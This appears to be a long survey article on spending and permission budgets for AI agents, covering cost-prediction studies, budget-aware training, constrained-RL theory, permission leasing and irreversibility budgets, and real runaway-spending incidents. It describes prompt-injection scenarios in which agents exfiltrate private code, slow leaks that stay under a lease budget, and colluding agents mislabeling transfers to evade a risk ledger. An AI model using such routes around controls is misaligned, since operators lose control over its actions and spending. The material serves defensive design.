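This method got 33.8% of answers exactly right across four sets of questions, using five tool calls and a 20-billion-parameter model. A majority vote among independent attempts got 33.4% with twenty calls. With ten calls, majority voting got 26.8% and exploring lines at random got 21.5%. Adding the scores to random exploration raised its result to 30.9%, and also adding the exponent 1/r raised it to 38.8%.

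### How well agents predict their own costs

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can predict how much more budget a task will need. They recorded complete runs without a budget limit, then replayed each run up to each step except the last. At each of these points, they asked the model either to give lower and upper bounds on the amount still needed or to declare that it could no longer finish within the budget. They call this progressive interval estimation.

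The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. Three of the four environments tested the internal token budget, and the fourth tested a three-part external budget. The last column covers only cases in which the task could be finished.

| Environment | Task | Limit | Intervals that contained the true cost, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
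| Sokoban | push boxes onto targets in a puzzle | 2,500 tokens | 9% to 46% |
| Search-R1 | answer questions by searching | 3,500 tokens | 0% to 37% |
| SWE-bench | fix reported software problems | 160 turns | 7% to 44% |
| Warehouse | manage stock and credit for 24 weeks | dollars, weeks and storage space | 17% to 50% |

Task success correlated only weakly with budget awareness (about 0.35). On Search-R1, for example, Opus solved more tasks than Sonnet (75.8% against 71.1%), but its intervals contained the true cost less often (23.1% against 36.5%). Lin and colleagues give the correlation for all 20 pairs of model and environment, but Warehouse has no success rate, so the figure probably covers only 15 pairs.

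In all 20 pairs, models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On Warehouse, projecting the average spending so far often predicted dollar costs as well as the models did, but the models usually predicted storage use better.

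Although these warnings came late, stopping a run at the first declaration of impossibility would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were close to zero on Search-R1, where runs are short. The calculation uses recorded runs and leaves out the tokens needed to ask for an estimate at every step, so the net savings would be smaller.

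Training helped more with yes-or-no predictions than with amounts. On Sokoban, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90% after fine-tuning on example answers. The share of its predicted cost ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47%, but only after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good estimates. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed because the model either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

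Results differed widely between environments. After training, coverage was 78.5% on Warehouse, where every run has 12 turns, and zero on SWE-bench. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward in another. An operator would probably need records from the agent's actual work to train a useful estimator.

### Training agents to spend within a limit

An agent that can predict how much of its budget a task will use may still exceed that budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters to finish tasks within a stated budget, showing them their total and remaining budget at every turn (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, 2026). Before this training, the smaller agent completed only 19% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps on AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, and the larger one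 completed only 37%.

The researchers compared several reward rules by the share of tasks solved within budget. The table shows how far, on average, each rule fell short of the best rule at each budget.

| Reward rule | Average shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stop training runs at the limit | 7.56 |
| Let runs continue, but give no reward for overspending | 3.33 |
| Same, but give −1 for overspending | 6.00 |
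| Charge for how often and how far runs overspend | 2.92 |

Agents learned more from runs that continued past the limit than from runs that stopped there. The fixed penalty of −1 generally produced the fewest overruns, but it makes an honest failure within budget worth more than a success over budget, so the agents may have become too hesitant near the limit. The last rule uses a learned penalty that rises when agents overspend a given budget too often. Each budget has its own penalty, because otherwise staying within generous budgets could offset overspending on tight ones.

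The better of the trained agents also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, averaging nearly two with 10 steps and about 1.5 with 32. An agent trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget. Still, no rule eliminated overspending, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget needs a cutoff. Their agents also handle only one resource at a time.

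In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained their agent, AnySearch, with a running count of the searches it had left, while lowering its limit from five searches to one. They then removed the count, and the agent learned to work from the limit alone. They gave a smaller reward for saving searches on questions the agent often got wrong, so that it wouldn't save searches at the expense of accuracy.

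With a limit of five searches, AnySearch answered 43.1% of questions exactly right, compared with 22.7% for BATS on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Most of this gap seems to come from training in how to search, since StepSearch, which was also trained but not with varying budgets, reached 40.3%. AnySearch's accuracy kept rising with limits of six to eight searches, which were not used in its training.

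### One long task instead of many rounds

Bandits with knapsacks adds up rewards from rounds that affect each other only through the budget. In a long task, one step can also change how likely a later step is to succeed. For example, an agent might have $3 to fix one bug. Searching the code costs $1 and fixes nothing by itself. Attempting a repair costs $2 and works 90% of the time after a search, but only 10% without one.

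An agent that scores each step by its immediate reward minus a charge for its cost will never choose the search, because the search brings no immediate reward. It goes straight to the repair and succeeds 10% of the time. Liu, Tian and colleagues reject budget prices because the value of a tool call lies mostly in what it makes possible later.

The value of an extra dollar also varies here. The agent's chance of success is 10% with $2, 90% with $3 and still 90% with $4, so the third dollar adds 0.8 expected successes and the fourth adds none. By contrast, in the running example with 1,000 tasks, every extra dollar between $200 and $1,000 added 0.625 successes.

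Regret is awkward to use for a single task, such as fixing a bug, because there are no later rounds over which the average loss could shrink. Counting each step as a round doesn't help, because the reward comes only at the end, and only if the bug is fixed, and a bad first step can ruin the later ones.

A Markov decision process is a better model for this case, because each action can change the situation that the agent faces next. Adding the remaining budget b to the situation s gives

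V(s, b) = max over affordable actions a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′, b − c(a))]

V is the best average reward from that point on, and P is the chance that action a leads to situation s′. For the bug, this gives 0.9, with searching as the best first action. The calculation enforces the limit exactly, but it requires knowing the costs and probabilities for every situation.

### What the guarantees require

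Even with all that information, finding a good plan can be slow. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when a budget must hold at every moment, finding any non-trivial, approximately optimal plan is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case probably doesn't exist. If the agent may exceed the budget by a small amount, and no single cost is too large, an algorithm can find a plan with the best possible value in reasonable time. An operator with $500 could set the budget at $490 and allow an excess of $10, but the plan would be optimal only for a budget of $490.

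*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a guarantee if the starting budget covers the lowest expected cost of the task. Its rule for random outcomes changes the agent's allowance after each step. Leaving out the discount on later costs, the rule is

new allowance = lowest expected cost from here + (old allowance − expected cost before the step)

An agent with an allowance of $10 and an expected cost of $7 has $3 to spare. If a step goes badly and finishing will now cost at least $9 on average, the allowance rises to $12. If the step goes well, the allowance falls in the same way. The limit therefore holds on average, but a single run can exceed $10. The guarantee also relies on accurate cost estimates, which the agents in Lin and colleagues' tests didn't have.

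Other results let the agent learn from repeated tasks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives every task its own budget and ends the task when spending exceeds it. Regret is again a useful measure here because it adds up losses over many tasks, each with several steps. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) instead sets one hard budget for all tasks together. The agent stays within this budget with high probability, provided the budget is larger than the total loss or overspending the method could incur under a soft limit.

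The guarantee for separate task budgets assumes a fixed set of situations that the agent can meet repeatedly and learn from, which a language model's long conversations don't provide.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* has a theorem for a single run of a language agent. It shows that, with a large enough budget, the search will probably reach a line whose score is high enough to produce an answer. The theorem assumes that some line makes measurable progress at every step. The number of steps it requires is

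(1/p)·(K + √(2K·ln(1/ε)) + 2·ln(1/ε))

where K is the number of good steps needed, ε is the accepted chance of failure and p is the lowest chance of picking the right line. With three good steps, a 5% chance of failure, ten open lines, scores from 1 to 10 and an exponent of at most 5, this comes to about 13 million steps. The experiments allowed at most 20 tool calls. The answer could also be wrong, since the theorem concerns only the model's own score.

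Operators can get a more modest assurance from testing. Lamb and colleagues set a maximum share of tasks that may overspend at each budget as their training target, and operators can measure that share on test tasks. If 300 test tasks produce no overruns, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This holds only if the test tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work, and the result puts no upper limit on how much money a rare overrun could cost.

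## Budgets for permissions and irreversible actions: 2004 to 2026

Using a permission doesn't use it up, so an operator who wants to budget permissions has to count something else. The first such schemes covered employees with access to secrets or medical records and weighted each access by its risk. Two proposals from autumn 2026 adapt the idea to agents. One deducts from the budget for every minute that an agent holds extra authority, and the other deducts for the loss that each action is likely to leave behind.

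### Risk tokens for people

In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, reviewed the rules for classified documents and concluded that they had the wrong goal. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could accept losing each year, then share information more widely until it reached that level of risk. Under this approach, taking less risk than the limit allows is wasteful, like the $300 that the always-cheap agent leaves unspent.

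The panel also wanted to price each access instead of each document. The Washington Times (2004) quoted the panel's example that showing a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing the same person a paper copy. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the currency JASON proposed. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would cost more tokens, and employees would get new tokens every year.

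Later schemes let employees buy tokens in a market, or charged them only for access in a grey area between what the rules clearly allowed and clearly forbade. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) found two faults with the grey-area scheme. It gave the most tokens to people with the highest clearance, who could then do the most damage, and it didn't address misuse of permissions that people already had. Another scheme gave each job a risk budget, rewarded employees who used less and punished those who ran out. *Towards a Game Theoretic Authorisation Model* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2010) objected that the scheme assumed punishment was certain and always severe enough to deter.

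Their own system was meant for places such as hospitals, where strict rules can delay treatment. Staff at eight Norwegian hospitals had made 17% of all record accesses through an override for exceptional cases, far too many for anyone to check. Salim and colleagues keep the usual job roles but make every access cost something. If C is the most harm a task could do and W is the sum of those figures for all tasks in a role, using the task through that role costs

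price = C + (W/C − 1)

A task with C = 5 in a role with W = 15 uses 7 units of the budget. The second term raises this number for more powerful roles, so users have a reason to work through the least powerful role that is sufficient. People outside the role can also perform the task, but the number of units is multiplied. With a multiplier of five, an intern would use 35 units per task, and a weekly budget of 200 would cover five such tasks.

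The budget limits the total damage a person can do, however many records their role can open. If opening each record uses 2 units, a budget of 200 units allows at most 100 records. A hospital can forbid a combination of roles by setting the multiplier to infinity.

Salim and colleagues didn't test the system and had several doubts about it. Staff might avoid opening records they need, to save their budget for something more urgent, or rush to spend what is left before it expires. Administrators would have to price every task and estimate how often each employee needs it. Curious staff might also learn from visible prices which records belong to famous patients.

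Another problem was how large to make the budgets. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that researchers had mostly studied how to use them instead. The thesis *Approaches to access control under uncertainty* shows that the best size can always be calculated, given the relevant information about the context.

### Renting authority by the minute

Some of these doubts matter less for software. An agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired. But it lacks the fear of an audit that gave employees a reason to save, so the system has to enforce the budget.

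Parkinson and colleagues begin with the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with a common type of access token. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising one project's open issues takes only two read-only tools. Anyone who can slip an instruction into the text the agent reads could use the rest of its access. Asking the user to approve each additional permission doesn't help much if the user nearly always agrees, and one vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests.

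Their proposal, elastic least privilege, has five parts:

- The baseline is the small amount of authority that the agent always holds, at no charge.
- The envelope is the most that the agent can ever obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling is a list of operations and combinations that no budget can buy.
- A lease gives the agent an extra permission for a limited time. In the paper's example, it lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can give the permission back early to save money.
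- The budget pays for leases by the minute and refills steadily up to a maximum. If it runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline. If it can't cover a new request, the owner decides whether to add credit for that task.

The price of a permission depends on its power, for which Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. It also depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel. An agent with all three can read a malicious instruction, collect private data and send it away. If φ is the share of these properties that the agent already has, counting the one it is asking for, every price is multiplied by

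1/(1 − φ)

| Properties | φ | Multiplier | Reading, per minute | Writing, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All three | 1 | infinite | refused | refused |

The multiplier applies to everything the agent has on lease, so adding a permission can increase the units an existing one uses. Suppose the agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and needs to repair a public project. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access alone would use 9, because changes to a public project are an outside channel. Together they use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12, more than the 10.5 they would use separately.

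Returning a permission doesn't remove the property that came with it. For example, an agent that has read private code still has that code in its context, so the system counts the agent as having sensitive data until the session ends. Requests made in quick succession also use more of the budget.

Parkinson and colleagues haven't built or tested their proposal, elastic least privilege. They illustrate it with a short simulation whose parameters they picked to make its behavior visible. In one scenario, an agent reads the code for six minutes, then adds write access for another six, and uses 93 units of its budget. Leasing read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In another scenario, a malicious instruction makes the agent collect private code. It gets into eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its 600 units run out. The ceiling blocks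 its attempts to publish the code, which the budget alone wouldn't have prevented.

They do prove a limit on how much extra authority the agent can hold. Write e_t for the total power of its leases at time t, b for the budget at the start and r for the refill rate. Over any period of length L,

total of e_t over the period ≤ b + r·L + any credit the owner adds

With 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, this comes to 900 units over an hour. Combining sensitive data with untrusted input triples the units used, so the agent could hold read access to at most five private repositories for the whole hour, even without the extra units deducted for repeated requests. The proof assumes the agent can't act by any other route. For example, actions taken through a tool that keeps its own password wouldn't be counted.

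The budget limits how long an agent holds permissions, but a leak takes only seconds. Suppose an agent under attack opens one private repository every ten minutes, reads it within a minute and returns the permission. With the example's parameters, each visit costs about 6 units, including the surcharge, while the budget can regain 50 between visits. The agent could read all 48 private repositories in eight hours without exhausting its budget. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that operators either apply the ceiling to any authority whose misuse can't be undone or require approval for each use.

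Some evidence supports one part of the idea, that agents choose weaker tools when they can see the cost of more powerful ones. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 544 tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. Adding a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to every tool description reduced the premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but adding response times did not reduce it.

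On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. They worked better alongside an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The agents could ignore the labels, so the experiment doesn't show what an enforced budget would add.

### Charging for what can't be undone

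An agent can also do damage with permissions it is supposed to have. A purchasing agent needs to be able to buy things, for example, but it may buy too much. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) suggested an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must stop for human approval when the total reaches a limit. Groups also have a shared limit. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have budgets of 5 each but may use only 25 between them.

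Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, developed the idea in September into an account measured in expected losses. A trusted program that the agents can't alter handles each action like this:

1. Identify the type of action from the tool and the request, and look up the charge. The agent has no say in either. An action that the program doesn't recognise gets the highest charge that could apply.
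2. Check that the charge fits within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole organisation.
3. If it fits, reserve the amount in all three accounts and let the action go ahead. Otherwise refuse it, or refer it to someone with a separate, limited allowance for exceptions.
4. Confirm the charge once the action is final, or release it if the action is cancelled.

The charge is a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery. In Mohammadi's simulation, a buyer who regrets a purchase recovers 75% of its value on average. In 95% of cases the loss is at most 52%, so the charge is 52% of the price. A $15,000 purchase uses $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss is $3,750.

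The simulation has 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order and a cap on how often it can buy. Together they are supposed to risk no more than $250,000. A jump in a supplier's prices makes them all try to buy at once. Every order stayed within the individual limits, but the group exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The group never exceeded that amount when the agents had a shared account.

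| Agents | Average loss with separate limits | Average loss with a shared account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within $250,000 | about $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 | about $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | about $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | about $120,000 |

A thousand agents with separate limits lost 48 times the permitted amount. Much of the growth in losses follows from the set-up, because the shared limit stayed at $250,000 while the number of buyers rose. Lower individual limits wouldn't be a good solution. Splitting the $250,000 equally among 50 agents would give each one $5,000, which is too little for a typical $15,000 purchase, even on a day when the other 49 buy nothing.

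Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker had instant information and at 2.2 times when its information was 50 time steps old. The rush of buying lasted 50 steps, so the delayed breaker was hardly better than no shared control. The account avoids this problem because it counts a purchase before the money leaves.

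This protection also reduces how much the agents do. The shared account let through all routine purchases before the price jump, but only 14% of the purchases the jump triggered. It then blocked even routine purchases until the budget was renewed. Letting someone approve up to 50 exceptions brought activity after the rush back to 93% of normal, but added $75,000 in approved risk. With separate budgets for each workflow, one workflow could complete 89% of its work when another misbehaved, instead of 48%.

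### When the charge is wrong

A budget of this kind depends on accurate charges. When charges were half the correct level, the group exceeded its real loss limit in 32% of runs, with no sign of a problem in the account. When charges were four times too high, the agents carried out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. Mohammadi prefers overcharging to undercharging because the operator notices it.

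Dishonest labels did more harm. In one test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in small transfers. The account let through $459,000 when it charged the transfers correctly, but $1 million when they were mislabeled as refundable. With the false labels, the group exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. The program therefore identifies the type of action itself rather than relying on the agent's description.

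Honest charges can also be too low when the same event affects many agents. If the event that triggers the buying also makes purchases hard to reverse, average recovery might drop from 75% to 25%. The average loss is then 75% of the price, but the charge is still 52%. In a test of this case, the group exceeded its limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charge five time steps into the rush reduced that share to 39%, but raising it after ten steps made no difference.

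Shared causes like this are probably common. Mohammadi examined public records of agents that encountered the same malicious instruction while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents took the same outside action, such as sending a message or making a payment.

Charging for the loss at the 95th percentile, which banks call value-at-risk, can also miss rare, large losses. An action that loses $100,000 in 4% of cases and nothing otherwise would incur no charge, because its loss is zero in more than 95% of cases. If 50 agents each take this action independently, the total charge is still zero, but the chance of at least one $100,000 loss is 87%. Mohammadi mentions expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases, as a measure that behaves better when risks add up. Averaging over the worst 5% of cases would give a charge of $80,000 for this action.

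### Copies and helpers

Agents can start other agents, and some can rewrite their own code or run several versions of themselves. Each copy might inherit all of its parent's permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. A system that checks each successor separately would approve both, but together they can spend 200 units.

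Under their rules, the successors have to share what the parent has left:

child budget 1 + child budget 2 + … ≤ parent's budget − what the parent has spent

If the parent has spent 30 units, its two successors might get 40 and 30. The parent loses its authority in the same step, so the old and new versions can never spend at the same time. Going back to an earlier version doesn't restore the budget. If the successor with 40 units spends 10 and then returns to its parent's original code, it continues with at most 30.

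Permissions need a separate rule, because adding them up doesn't show what two copies of an agent could do together. If one copy keeps permission to read customer data and the other keeps permission to send email, together they might send out the data, which nobody authorised. Zhu and Wang require a single grant to cover the whole action, including where the data came from and where it is going. The checkpoint therefore has to detect that the email contains data the other copy read.

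Withdrawing an agent's authority also withdraws the authority of all its descendants, including those that are offline at the time. The system checks an agent's ancestry whenever it tries to do something that requires permission, so it doesn't have to find and stop the descendants. Zhu and Wang prove these properties assuming that every protected action passes through the checkpoint and that the records are complete and authentic. Their program made the expected decision in all 64 test runs, which covered 32 cases.

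Parkinson and colleagues instead let helpers draw on the parent's budget. Helpers also inherit the properties of the session, so an agent can't get around the ceiling by having one helper read private data and another publish it. A common budget is more flexible than fixed shares, since money that one helper doesn't need remains available to the others. But helpers on different computers have to check the same account before they spend, or two of them could spend the same money. How to divide a budget among agents with different owners is still an open question.

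### Why permissions are unlike money in the theory

Once someone has set the charges, a risk budget resembles the budget in bandits with knapsacks, and an agent could run one of that problem's learning algorithms on the charges. But the algorithms' guarantees depend on features of money that permissions mostly lack.

The theory adds up the costs of actions regardless of their order, but the risk of a permission depends on what the agent already holds and what it has read. Write access to a public project is fairly harmless until the agent has seen private code, which it can then leak there. A single budget price can't represent this, because the same action should carry a small penalty in one session and be ruled out in the next. A Markov decision process can represent it if the state includes the properties the agent has acquired, such as having read private code, but this approach remains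 impractical for agents with long conversations.

The theory also requires each cost to be small compared with the budget. Mohammadi's buyers come close to breaking this condition. The largest charge is 52% of $50,000, or $26,000, so the $250,000 budget covers fewer than ten purchases of that size. For a choice between buying and not buying, the budget term in Badanidiyuru and colleagues' regret bound then allows a loss of about 46% of the best possible reward, even ignoring constants and logarithms. If one action could lose the whole $250,000, the budget would cover only one such action, and the bound would exceed the best possible reward.

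Learning by trial is also unacceptable for such actions. A learner can find out what a model costs by calling it, but an operator can't let an agent delete a production database to find out how bad that would be. The damage also doesn't always appear in time to learn from it. Salim and colleagues cite an industry report in which organisations discovered more than 70% of data breaches only weeks after they happened. Until the damage is discovered, the agent sees only the charge that somebody assigned in advance.

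For this reason, even a regret bound based on the charges would reveal little about actual harm. It would show that the agent gets nearly as much done as the best strategy with the same risk budget, but the real losses could still be far higher than the charges. None of these permission schemes, from JASON's tokens to the Irreversibility Budget, has any regret bound.

These papers prove bookkeeping properties, namely that a correct ledger never lets charges exceed the budget and that copies never hold more than their parent had left. Parkinson and colleagues point out that their limit on extra authority would hold for any metered budget, and that the multiplier and the visible prices add nothing to it. The limit also holds for any positive prices, including badly chosen ones, such as the same price for deleting a database as for reading one file.

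## Spending caps on deployed agents and how they have failed: 2025 and 2026

A spending cap can be set without estimating harm, because every model call and rented server has a price. Providers already track this spending, and most let customers choose an amount at which service stops. Agents have still run up bills far above what their operators meant to spend. Sometimes nothing was in place to stop them. In other cases the limit relied on outdated spending figures or didn't cover some of the agent's spending.

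### What providers do at the limit

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes spend alerts, which send a notification but let requests continue, and hard limits, which make requests fail with error 429, the standard web code for "too many requests". A monthly amount becomes a hard limit only if the operator also switches on an option to enforce it. Hard limits can apply to a whole organization or to one project. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists a hard limit for a single API key, the secret code that identifies a program and charges its calls to an account.

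These settings haven't always worked the same way. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted wording from OpenAI's settings page under which OpenAI would reject requests once a project passed its monthly limit. An undated post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes different wording, under which requests continued and the budget only triggered alerts. An operator can test how a limit works today by setting it to $1 on a test project and checking whether calls fail once spending passes that amount.

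Anthropic caps monthly spending by usage tier, from $500 on the Start tier to $200,000 on the Scale tier. Customers can set lower limits for their organization or for a workspace within it. A request that hits the tier cap gets error 429, and one that hits the customer's own limit usually gets error 400, which normally means the request itself is faulty.

The choice of error code matters because programs react to it automatically. Exceeding a rate limit also causes error 429, and the right response is to wait a few seconds and try again. Once a spending cap is reached, retrying is pointless until someone raises it or a new month begins, so a harness that treats every 429 as a short delay could keep retrying for weeks. Both companies' responses also include a more detailed code that distinguishes the two cases.

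Google's *Billing* describes two overlapping systems for limiting spending on its Gemini models. Monthly caps start at $250 for the lowest paid tier, and customers can also set caps for each project. The billing data behind the project caps can be about ten minutes late, and batch jobs may also exceed the caps. Under Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, customers are responsible for any overspending during the delay.

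The other system, described in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, covers the Gemini models and three other services. It estimates costs from list prices, which is faster than waiting for the actual bill. When spending reaches the limit, the system pauses new requests, but those already running finish and the customer pays for them. If an operator lifts the cap by hand without also raising the amount, the cap stays off for the rest of the month.

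Some caps don't cover all spending. A Google Cloud cap covers one service in one project, and it doesn't stop charges for servers or storage that are already running. On Anthropic's platform, a limit on the default workspace may miss usage by Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service, although the organization's limit includes it.

A cap can also stop work too early. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reports that requests failed for about 15 hours although the account showed only ¥9,089 of spending.

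### A cap for every developer

Companies can also enforce their own spending caps. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway, a program that passes developers' requests to a model and limits what each developer can spend per day, week or month. Before each request, the gateway looks up how much the developer has spent. After the response, it counts the tokens and adds their estimated cost to that total.

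A developer with $1 left can therefore start 50 requests at once. All 50 pass the check, because none has cost anything yet. If each costs $1, the developer ends up $49 over the cap.

Two other features could surprise an operator. If the database with the spending records doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway allows the request unless the operator has set it to block it. This keeps developers working during a fault but leaves their spending uncapped. An organization-wide cap of $500 applies to each developer separately, so a company with 200 developers could spend $100,000 a month without anyone exceeding a cap.

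### Authority for a single purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a user authorise a shopping agent's payments by signing a digital "mandate" that the other parties to a payment can check. If the agent will buy something later without asking again, the mandate can state a price limit, the permitted merchants and an expiry time. Visa and Mastercard launched agent programmes in April 2025 that replace the card number with a token, a stand-in number that the network can tie to a particular agent and to the cardholder's conditions.

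Each mandate caps only its own purchase, so ten mandates for up to $100 each authorise up to $1,000 in total, and all ten purchases can be valid. In Mohammadi's simulation, each purchasing agent likewise kept to its own limit while the group spent far too much. An operator who wants a firm cap on total spending still needs someone to add up the purchases. A mandate's expiry time only limits how long a mistaken mandate remains usable.

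### A loop with nothing to stop it

In the clearest accidental overrun of 2026, an accounting agent at a global financial company ran up a $50,000 cloud bill. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec (2026) used it for the headline of *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarizes the case second-hand.

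An agent was resolving discrepancies in a company's ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the billing databases.

The agent mistook a permanent fault for a temporary one, and nothing outside the agent stopped it. No attacker was involved. Estimating the cost of finishing would have helped only if the estimate accounted for possible failure. INTENT's formula assigns an infinite expected cost to a call that can never succeed, but only if the agent recognises that the chance of success is zero.

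A rule that stopped the agent after 20 failed attempts in a row would have done more to limit the loss. The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so the rule would have kept the loss to about $67. Churchill recommends checking total spending and call rate before every paid call, and handing over to a person when the agent meets an error it can't resolve.

### A bill that arrived a day late

In May 2026 an agent asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent's operator wanted an index of the network and had given the agent a deadline and full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Lan Tian (2026) documented the encounter in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

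According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), an agent decided it needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers. It described them in a template, which AWS uses to set up everything at once, and then applied the template repeatedly. Each time, AWS created another copy of the whole set. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 appeared on their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The community estimated that a server rented for $5 a month could have done the job.

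Members of the network also played tricks on the agent, so it may not have caused the whole bill by itself. Even so, a call-by-call budget would not capture the cost of the duplicated servers, because a request to create a server costs almost nothing and the charges build up for as long as the server exists.

If the operator had set an AWS budget, it would probably have acted too late, because AWS budgets rely on cost data that can be up to 24 hours old. The log of actions records the creation of a server within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on such actions. It also recommends a rule that prevents the agent's account from creating large servers, which would have made the first request fail.

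### How far a late stop overshoots

A cap that works from late figures stops the agent only after it has spent more. The excess has two parts:

overshoot = s·d + n·m

Here s is the spending rate, d is the delay before a cost shows up, n is the number of calls still running when the stop takes effect, and m is the cost of each. To get a safe upper limit, the operator should use the highest rate and the highest cost per call.

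Take the operator with $500 and a strong model at $1 a call, and suppose that 20 copies of the agent work in parallel. Each call takes two minutes, so together they spend $10 a minute. The cap reads figures that are ten minutes old:

10 × 10 + 20 × 1 = $120

When the meter reaches $500, the copies have already spent another $100, and the 20 calls in progress add $20. The final bill is $620, 24% over the cap. To stay within $500, the operator would have to set the cap at $380. Google Cloud similarly advises customers to set a cap slightly below what they can afford.

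Such a rate is plausible. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after they had deleted all their API keys, though this may have been delayed billing for earlier usage.

The table shows the first part of the overshoot, s·d, for three rates. The DN42 figure assumes the agent spent the money evenly over 24 hours.

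| Spending rate | 1 minute late | 10 minutes late | 24 hours late |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent, about $4.50 a minute | $4.50 | $45 | $6,500 |
| 20 copies in the example, $10 a minute | $10 | $100 | $500, because the 1,000 tasks run out |
| Accounting agent, at least $830 a minute | $830 | $8,300 | almost the whole $50,000, because the loop ended within an hour |

A safety margin works only if the operator knows the agent's highest possible spending rate. The $380 cap suits an agent that spends $10 a minute, but if the same agent fell into a loop like the accounting agent's, it would spend more than $8,000 before the cap took effect.

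Rate limits help here because they slow spending. On Anthropic's Start tier, an agent can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 new input tokens a minute and receive up to 100,000 output tokens. At list prices, these tokens cost $4 + $4 = $8 a minute, or at most $80 over a ten-minute delay. On the Scale tier, the figures are $64 a minute and $640. An operator can lower these limits for each workspace, and halving them halves the overshoot. But stored input doesn't count towards the limits, and agents with long conversations use a lot of it. Other models have separate limits, so an agent that uses several can spend faster.

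Users report exceeding their caps by amounts that delay may not fully explain. David's post *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* describes a Gemini project with a monthly limit of €600 that reached €1,006.55 at the end of May 2026. A ten-minute delay could account for the extra €406.55 only if spending ran at about €40 a minute. The post gives no rate and doesn't mention an agent, and its title suggests that somebody else was using the account. It includes no confirmation of the cause from Google.

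### A second key and a card that recharged itself

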